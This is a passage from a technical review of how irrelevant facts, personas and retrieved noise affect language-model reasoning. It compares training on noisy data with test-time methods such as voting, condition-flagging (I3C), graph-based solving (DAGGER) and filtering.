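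On noisy problems within the training range, 41.3 percent of the clean-trained copy's solutions used the right quantities (path accuracy), but only 35.9 percent were also correct at every step. So about one in eight solutions with the right quantities had a calculation error. For the mixed copy, it was about one in fifty (74.7 percent used the right quantities and 73.2 percent were also correct at every step). Most failures were in the choice of quantities, but Yang and colleagues infer that distractors also disturb the arithmetic.

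These results all come from one small model and from problems that share a set of sentence templates. The same program generates the training and test distractors, so the model could have learned to recognize that program's style, as BiDAF did with AddSent. The experiment varies the amount of noise but not its form.

### A search guided by a second model

Even the hard-trained copy solved only 18.6 percent of the noisy problems with 16 to 22 steps. To improve on this, Yang and colleagues added a process reward model, a second model that scores unfinished solutions. They trained it on a fine-tuned model's solutions to about 6,000 problems. A program found the first mistake in each solution, which could be a calculation error or an unneeded quantity. It labelled the steps before the mistake as good and the rest as bad.

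The search builds a solution one step at a time:

1. The main model writes several candidates for the next step.
2. The process reward model scores the solution so far with each candidate added.
3. The search keeps the best candidates and continues from each of them until the solutions are complete.

The search raised step accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 points on problems within the training range, depending on the training set, and by 2.6 to 6.3 points on longer problems. The medium-trained copy gained the most, rising from 7.2 to 13.5 percent on the longer problems, and the paper gives this gain as its headline figure. The hard-trained copy scored higher than that even without the search, and reached 24.2 percent with it. The five copies stayed in the same order on the longer problems, so the search didn't make up for a poor choice of training noise.

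The search also needs more compute because the main model writes several versions of each step. The paper doesn't compare the search with other ways to use that compute, such as generating several complete solutions and taking the most common answer.

### Kinds of irrelevant facts about families

GSM-DC varies the number of distractors, while an older benchmark, *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), varies how they connect to the relevant facts. Models read short stories and must work out how two of the characters are related. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank then calls his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. Brett must therefore be Jim's grandfather.

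The facts in this solution form a path through the family tree from Brett to Jim. Sinha and colleagues add three kinds of facts that the solution doesn't need:

- Supporting facts make a detour between two people on the path. Here they could name a woman who is the mother of both Frank and Boyd. A solver could use them to reach the same answer by a longer route.
- Dead-end facts lead from one of the two people in the question to someone off the path, such as Jim's wife. The paper calls only this kind "irrelevant".
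- Disconnected facts are about people with no link to the path, such as another family.

The researchers trained seven networks on about 10,000 stories that take two or three steps to solve. Six read the stories as text, and the seventh, a graph attention network (GAT), received the facts directly as a graph. The table compares training on clean stories with training on stories that have the same kind of added facts as the test. It shows accuracy in percent for the GAT and two of the text models: MAC, which was designed for multi-step reasoning, and BERT-LSTM, which adds a trainable network on top of BERT.

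| Added facts at test | GAT: clean training | matched | MAC: clean training | matched | BERT-LSTM: clean training | matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 24 | 98 | 71 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Dead-end | 51 | 93 | 69 | 56 | 55 | 53 |
| Disconnected | 80 | 96 | 59 | 40 | 50 | 47 |

Matched training helped the GAT a great deal, but for the six text models it beat clean training in only 6 of 18 comparisons. One reason may be that the added facts were partly useful to the text models. Most of those trained on clean stories did better when the test stories contained supporting or dead-end facts than when they were clean. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences gave clues, for example about a character's gender.

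The text models also struggled with the wording. They became competitive with the GAT on clean stories when training and test used the same phrasings. Their results with added facts may therefore depend as much on how well they handle the wording as on how well they reason.

### Training on one kind and testing on another

Sinha and colleagues tested each noise-trained model only on its own kind of added facts. Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories*, used the same datasets and also tested models on kinds of added facts the models hadn't been trained on. Most of their models receive the facts as symbols instead of text. The next table gives accuracy in percent on three-step stories for an LSTM, which reads the facts as a sequence, and two graph networks, SGCN and AGNN.

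| Model and training | Test: clean | supporting | dead-end | disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, clean | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM, supporting | 5 | 90 | 23 | 37 |
| SGCN, clean | 100 | 34 | 94 | 92 |
| SGCN, supporting | 29 | 92 | 49 | 91 |
| AGNN, clean | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| AGNN, supporting | 98 | 95 | 56 | 94 |

The LSTM did well only on the kind of input it had trained on. Training with supporting facts left it almost unable to solve clean stories, the opposite of what the coverage hypothesis predicts. SGCN also lost most of its accuracy on clean stories. AGNN kept its accuracy on them, but training with supporting facts lowered its score on dead-end facts from 100 to 56 percent.

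Training on one kind of distractor can thus make a model worse at handling another. This may be because supporting facts always lead back to the solution, so a model trained only on them might learn to follow every chain of facts. That approach fails when a chain doesn't lead to the solution.

How much a model needs matched training also depends on its design. Li and Minervini changed the GAT to take more account of each relationship's type. After training on clean facts, their version scored 98.6 percent on three-step stories with supporting facts. The original GAT scored 24 percent on a mixture of two-step and three-step stories.

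It isn't clear why the LSTM failed on clean inputs when the hard-trained Llama model didn't. The Llama model was far larger and had been pre-trained on general text. Its training problems also had widely varying numbers of distractors, while the LSTM learned from scratch on stories that all had supporting facts. Any of these differences could be responsible.

### Personas in place of distracting facts

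A larger grid comes from Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, who attach a persona to each question. A persona is a short description of an invented person, written by a language model. The experiment uses three kinds:

- A similar persona suits the question. One example is Dr. Lila Voss, a probability theorist who likes logic puzzles.
- A dissimilar persona has nothing to do with it, such as Jasper Frost, a jazz saxophonist who refuses to own a calculator.
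- A random persona comes from a field picked at random, which may or may not suit the question.

A persona is a distractor in that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Unlike an irrelevant fact in GSM-DC, however, it adds no quantity to the problem, so a solver doesn't have to work out whether the answer depends on it. A model might also take it as a role to play. The experiment is therefore more about whether the input format should stay the same between training and test than about learning to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

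Huang and Guo fine-tuned eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 1,000 questions with worked solutions. They trained each model in four ways, with each kind of persona and without any, and tested it in the same four ways. They did this with two datasets, the carefully curated LIMO and a barely filtered sample of OpenThoughts. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-32B trained on the OpenThoughts sample and tested on AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of competition problems.

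| Persona in training | Test: none | random | similar | dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| Random | 33.3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Similar | 38.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Dissimilar | 35.0 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 63.3 |

The researchers conclude that a model does best when personas are present in both training and test, and that the kind of persona matters little. This is a looser form of matching. Strict matching gives the best score only in the first column, and the highest score in the grid came from training with similar personas and testing with dissimilar ones. The two exams total only 60 questions, and the 32-billion-parameter models answered each version once, so the order of the nine cells with personas in both training and test means little. The drop in the first column, from 57 percent to between 33 and 38, is harder to attribute to chance.

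GSM-DC showed the opposite pattern. Adding distractors at test badly hurt its clean-trained copy, but removing them didn't hurt its hard-trained one. With personas, adding them at test didn't hurt the model trained without them, but removing them hurt the models trained with them. Huang and Guo think that irrelevant context keeps a model from relying on shortcuts, so it learns more general ways to reason. That doesn't easily explain why the models trained with personas do so badly without them. They may instead have learned to treat a persona as the cue for the kind of reasoning in their training examples.

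### Does the advantage grow with model size?

Huang and Guo report that using personas in both phases changed the AIME average by −1 to +6 points in models with up to 8 billion parameters and raised it by more than 10 points in the two models with 32 billion, although their full results are less consistent.

The second large model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had no trouble when tested without personas. After training on OpenThoughts with any of the three kinds of persona, it averaged 75.0 percent on the two exams without a persona and between 70.0 and 81.7 percent with one. The version listed as trained and tested without personas averaged 48.3 percent, but its scores on all four benchmarks are identical to those the paper gives for the original model before fine-tuning. That result may therefore not come from a fine-tuned model. If so, part of the gain comes from fine-tuning rather than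 from personas. Among the LIMO runs, training and testing without personas gave this model its best AIME average, 80.0 percent.

One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, is a clear counterexample. After training on OpenThoughts with personas, it scored 62 to 65 percent on MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems, when the test had no personas. In the other 13 combinations, including every one with personas in both training and test, it scored below 7 percent. Scores that low suggest the model often failed to produce a usable answer, so they are weak evidence about its reasoning. But they contradict the paper's claim that the pattern holds in all eight models.

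The amount of training data also matters. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 15,000 OpenThoughts examples instead of 1,000, they saw no clear pattern. Averaged across persona types, the model's scores on the two exams were about 55 percent with personas in both training and testing, 48 percent with none, and 39 percent with personas only in training. The order is the same as before, but using personas in both training and testing has a smaller advantage over using none.

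A better test of the matching hypothesis would replace each persona in the grid with an irrelevant quantity from the same problem. If the large models still did worse when the extra text was missing at test, the GSM-DC result might not extend beyond its templates. Otherwise, that drop would probably be specific to personas.

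## Can distractors be handled at test time instead?

Changing the prompt or the input, without retraining the model, can recover much of the accuracy lost to distractors. On GSM-IC, Codex's accuracy rose from 72.4 to 88.1 percent when Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one. Other methods delete the distractors before the model answers, but they fail when they also delete information needed for the answer.

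### Noisy examples, an instruction and a vote

Shi and colleagues tried three changes to how they prompted Codex. They put an irrelevant sentence (the one about Liz's peaches) into the single solved example, added an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", or sampled 20 answers and took a vote. The table shows accuracy in percent for three styles of solved example. The GSM8K columns show whether the changes lower accuracy on ordinary problems.

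| | GSM-IC: step by step | subproblems | program | GSM8K: step by step | subproblems | program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean example | 72.4 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Noisy example | 76.8 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 58.6 |
| Clean example, instruction | 77.8 | 80.6 | 56.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| Noisy example, instruction | 78.1 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| Clean example, vote of 20 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 74.6 | – | – | – |

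The vote helped most with every style. For 99.7 percent of the problems, at least one of the 20 step-by-step answers was correct, so Codex could nearly always find the solution but didn't find it reliably. Even with the vote, it solved every version of only 30 of the 100 original problems. A vote can't help when the distractor misleads most of the samples in the same way, and it requires generating 20 answers instead of one. Yang and colleagues' guided search on GSM-DC also improves accuracy by using more compute.

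The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varies. With GPT-3.5, it added 2.9 points to the step-by-step prompt and only 0.4 to the prompt with subproblems. On DROP's football passages, which already contain many irrelevant numbers, it added between 1 and 2.6 points.

More solved examples don't always help. A prompt with four examples raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3 to 66.3 percent. But on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps, it lowered accuracy from 70.8 to 69.4 percent without the instruction and from 76.0 to 70.6 percent with it. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the examples.

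### Is a noisy example a form of matching?

A solved example doesn't change the weights, but it can demonstrate the kind of input that will follow, so the first two rows of the table work like a small train–test grid. On GSM-IC, the noisy example beat the clean one by 3 to 8 points. On GSM8K, the differences were −1.0, +2.1 and −1.2 points, so the noisy example caused no consistent loss on ordinary problems. These results fit coverage better than strict matching, although one sentence in one example is very little noise.

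Heavier noise in the examples can do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models eight solved logic problems, added distracting facts to some or all of them, and left the test question unaltered. The examples kept their correct solutions. On the hardest problems, accuracy changed as follows when all eight examples were noisy:

| | No examples | Clean examples | Noisy examples |
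|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with noisy examples than with none. When only a quarter of the examples were noisy, no model lost more than 3.4 points.

Qiu and colleagues explain this with a mixture. If a share ρ of the examples is noisy, the prompt gives the model evidence about its inputs of the form

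(1 − ρ) × clean + ρ × noisy,

and as ρ grows, this evidence describes an ordinary question less and less well. This is the matching hypothesis applied to the prompt. But Qiu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the statements in the noisy examples, which may account for some of the loss. And since the test questions stayed the same, the table has no column for noisy questions, where these examples might have helped. They don't always: eight noisy examples did nothing for Llama3-8B on GSM-NoOp.

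The effect is small in the two newest large models, so the choice of examples may matter less as models improve. I would still mix clean and noisy examples when the test noise is unknown.

### I3C

A general instruction leaves the model to work out what is irrelevant. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, name the suspects explicitly. Their method, I3C, has three steps:

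1. A program splits the problem into conditions with at most one quantity each. A small language model converts the conditions and the question into vectors. A condition becomes a candidate if its similarity to the question, or its average similarity to the other conditions, is below 0.5.
2. For each candidate, the main language model receives the whole problem and judges whether that condition is relevant to solving it.
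3. The judgments go into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant conditions, and the model solves the original problem.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo and no solved examples, I3C raised accuracy on GSM-IC's two-step problems from 87.0 to 92.7 percent, and on longer problems from 82.0 to 88.6 percent. With the general instruction, accuracy was 89.2 percent on two-step problems and 84.4 percent on longer ones.

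The similarity test does little to separate irrelevant conditions from relevant ones. It catches 98.6 percent of the irrelevant conditions, but it flags two thirds of all conditions. The main model then has to classify the flagged conditions as relevant or irrelevant, which takes about 2.18 extra calls per problem. Wu and colleagues found that the full procedure was still two to four times faster than voting over ten answers, with nearly the same accuracy.

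Not all of the gain comes from ignoring distractors. I3C raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 90.3 to 97.8 percent on SingleEq, a set of word problems with no irrelevant conditions. Perhaps the extra calls let the model start solving the problem early. In one published example, the model was supposed only to judge a condition, but it went on to calculate an answer to the whole problem, using the distractor and getting it wrong.

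Choosing the examples carefully worked about as well as judging the conditions. For solved examples, Wu and colleagues used the eight training problems whose conditions were least similar to their questions. Without any judgments in the prompt, these examples gave 92.7 percent on the two-step problems and 89.5 on the longer ones, compared with 84.3 and 83.0 for examples chosen for their complexity. Adding the judgments to the eight examples raised the scores to 96.0 and 94.1. Low similarity doesn't guarantee that an example contains a distractor, so these results support noisy examples only indirectly.

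### One problem, filtered twice

The judgments from I3C's second step could also be used to delete conditions instead of warning about them. One of Wu and colleagues' problems shows the risk of deleting them. A cobbler mends 3 pairs of shoes an hour. He works 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday, but on Friday he works only from 8 to 11 in the morning. Tom repaired 10 more umbrellas than he did last week. The question is how many pairs the cobbler can mend in a week.

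A correct filter deletes only the sentence about Tom. The cobbler then works 4 × 8 + 3 = 35 hours and mends 35 × 3 = 105 pairs.

In the actual run, the model correctly labeled Tom's umbrellas irrelevant, but it also labeled the Friday hours irrelevant. With both deleted, the best possible answer is 4 × 8 × 3 = 96. The model answered 24 because it also did not multiply by the four days. So the filter caused only part of the error, but without the Friday hours the model could not have calculated the right answer.

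When the full problem stayed in the prompt and the same wrong judgment was given as advice, the model still used the Friday hours and answered 105. The main argument for warning about suspected distractors instead of deleting them is that the model can still use a needed fact when the warning is wrong, which it can't do once the fact is deleted. Across GSM-IC, deletion scored 89.2 percent on two-step problems and 84.8 percent on longer ones, about 4 points below I3C on each.

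Small error rates add up when a problem needs several facts. If a filter keeps each needed fact with probability r, independently of the others, it keeps all k needed facts with probability r^k. At r = 0.95 and k = 4 this is 0.81, so the filter loses at least one needed fact from about one problem in five, including problems that had no distractors.

Warnings can also make a model, especially a weak one, discard numbers it needs. Wu and colleagues tried I3C with UL2-20B, using hand-written solved examples. Accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.0 percent on GSM-IC's two-step problems but fell from 25.2 to 22.2 percent on GSM8K, where only 6.2 percent of problems have an irrelevant condition. The likely cause is wrong judgments about which conditions are irrelevant, though Wu and colleagues don't check this. A team using such warnings therefore still has to know roughly how noisy its inputs are.

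### DAGGER

With DAGGER, Al Nazi and colleagues have the model label distractors while it sets up the calculation as a graph. Each node has a name, an operation such as "constant" or "subtract", a list of its input nodes, and a label that marks whether it is a distractor. A program finds the node for the final answer and works backwards through its inputs until it reaches constants.

In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, a store is selling 50, and her younger sister has 18. Jean eats 2, and her friend Mimi eats 3 a day. How many bags of 2 can Jean fill with what she has left? Gemma 3 12B, reasoning step by step, added the sister's and the store's lollipops to Jean's and answered 48. Qwen 3 8B added only the sister's and answered 23. DAGGER's graph marks 50, 18 and 3 as distractors and connects only Jean's numbers to the answer: (30 − 2) / 2 = 14.

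The program doesn't use the distractor labels; it excludes a quantity from the calculation when no path connects it to the final node. The labels still improve accuracy. When Al Nazi and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model without them, accuracy on MSVAMP with distractors was 60.4 percent instead of 65.4, while accuracy on clean problems hardly changed. Having to write down a decision about each number seems to improve the graph.

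The next table combines the clean and noisy Bangla problems. The trained versions learned from about 3,000 example graphs and then from reinforcement learning on another 3,000 questions.

| | Accuracy | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, step by step | 36.2 | 700 |
| Gemma 3 4B, graph, untrained | 33.3 | 399 |
| Gemma 3 4B, graph, trained | 47.3 | 349 |
| Gemma 3 12B, step by step | 55.7 | 599 |
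| Gemma 3 12B, graph, untrained | 61.7 | 316 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, trained | 69.4 | 359 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 71.4 | 3,128 |

The trained 12-billion-parameter model comes within 2 points of Qwen 3 8B with about a ninth of the tokens, but only the results for untrained models show the effect of changing the prompt. Without training, the graph helped the larger Gemma and hurt the smaller one, which often can't write a good graph. Even the larger model did worse with the graph on MGSM problems with distractors (47.7 versus 54.3 percent), and its overall gain comes from MSVAMP.

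GPT-4.1 also did slightly better with graphs than with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 69.2 against 64.9 percent on MGSM with distractors and 65.2 against 63.2 percent on MSVAMP. When it wrote an ordinary program instead, it scored only 56.0 and 49.6 percent. The gains from graphs may depend on the choice of prompt, since GPT-4.1's score on the English version of MGSM ranged from 78.4 to 89.6 percent across four step-by-step prompts.

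### Filtering retrieved passages

A perfect filter would greatly improve answers to questions about retrieved text. *Bactrainus* (2025) compares answers to multi-step questions when the model is given only the facts it needs and when it is given all the candidate passages. The extra text lowered F1 by 17.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 21.4 for the 70B version. A real filter would recover only part of these losses.

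*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that small filtering models can't do this job well, because the relevance of a piece of text depends on several other pieces at once. The cobbler's Friday hours fit this argument. They matter only because the question asks about a week and the other hours stop on Thursday. The paper supports its claim with a proof that a filter needs a larger network as the input gets longer. The proof doesn't show how badly a filter of a given size does on ordinary passages, but it is a reason to let the main model judge relevance.

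*END* (2025) removes distractors at test time. It splits the input into chunks, uses a simple classifier on the main model's early layers to find the noisy ones, and runs the model again on the rest. The paper claims that this adds no burden at inference, since the classifier needs only the early layers and the second run is much shorter. The saving depends on how much text the classifier removes, and the second run can't use a chunk that was removed by mistake.

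The same trade-off appears inside the network. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) replaced what a block of middle layers computes when irrelevant text is present with what it computes without any context. This restored 41 to 90 percent of the support that the correct answer had lost. But when the context was useful, the same replacement removed 45 to 87 percent of its benefit, so blocking the influence of context in this way doesn't separate useful context from irrelevant text.

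An imperfect filter probably leaves fewer but harder distractors, as reranking did in tests by Amiraz and colleagues. Training on random passages would therefore prepare a model poorly for the distractors that get through the filter.

### Filtering against training on noise

The most direct comparison is in *Lost in the Noise*, which uses the same noisy questions to test prompting, context engineering and training. Its three context-engineering methods rewrite the prompt, keep notes in an external memory, or organize the context into a playbook. None noticeably improved robustness. They often removed only part of the noise and sometimes threw out information the task needed, probably because the language models doing the cleaning can be distracted too.

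Reinforcement learning with RARE did better, but supervised fine-tuning did not. With hard negatives, reinforcement learning raised the two Qwen3 models' harmonic mean scores by 8.8 and 2.8 points, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 points for a special prompt. The comparison doesn't include a filter trained for the purpose, such as the one in *END*, so it is stronger evidence against general-purpose cleaning than against filtering in general.

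Training on noise doesn't recover all the lost accuracy either. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) notes that irrelevant context can make models reason more briefly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, then tested it on mathematics problems with 16,000 or 32,000 tokens of it. The model's reasoning returned almost to its normal length, even at twice the training maximum, but its accuracy stayed below the level it reached without irrelevant text.

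A team can also add a filter to a model trained on heavy noise, which makes its test inputs cleaner than its training data. This is harmless if training noise only has to cover the noise at test, but if the two have to match, the filter could lower accuracy even when it deletes nothing the model needs. Testing a noise-trained model with and without a filter would show which is true, but none of these studies reports that comparison.
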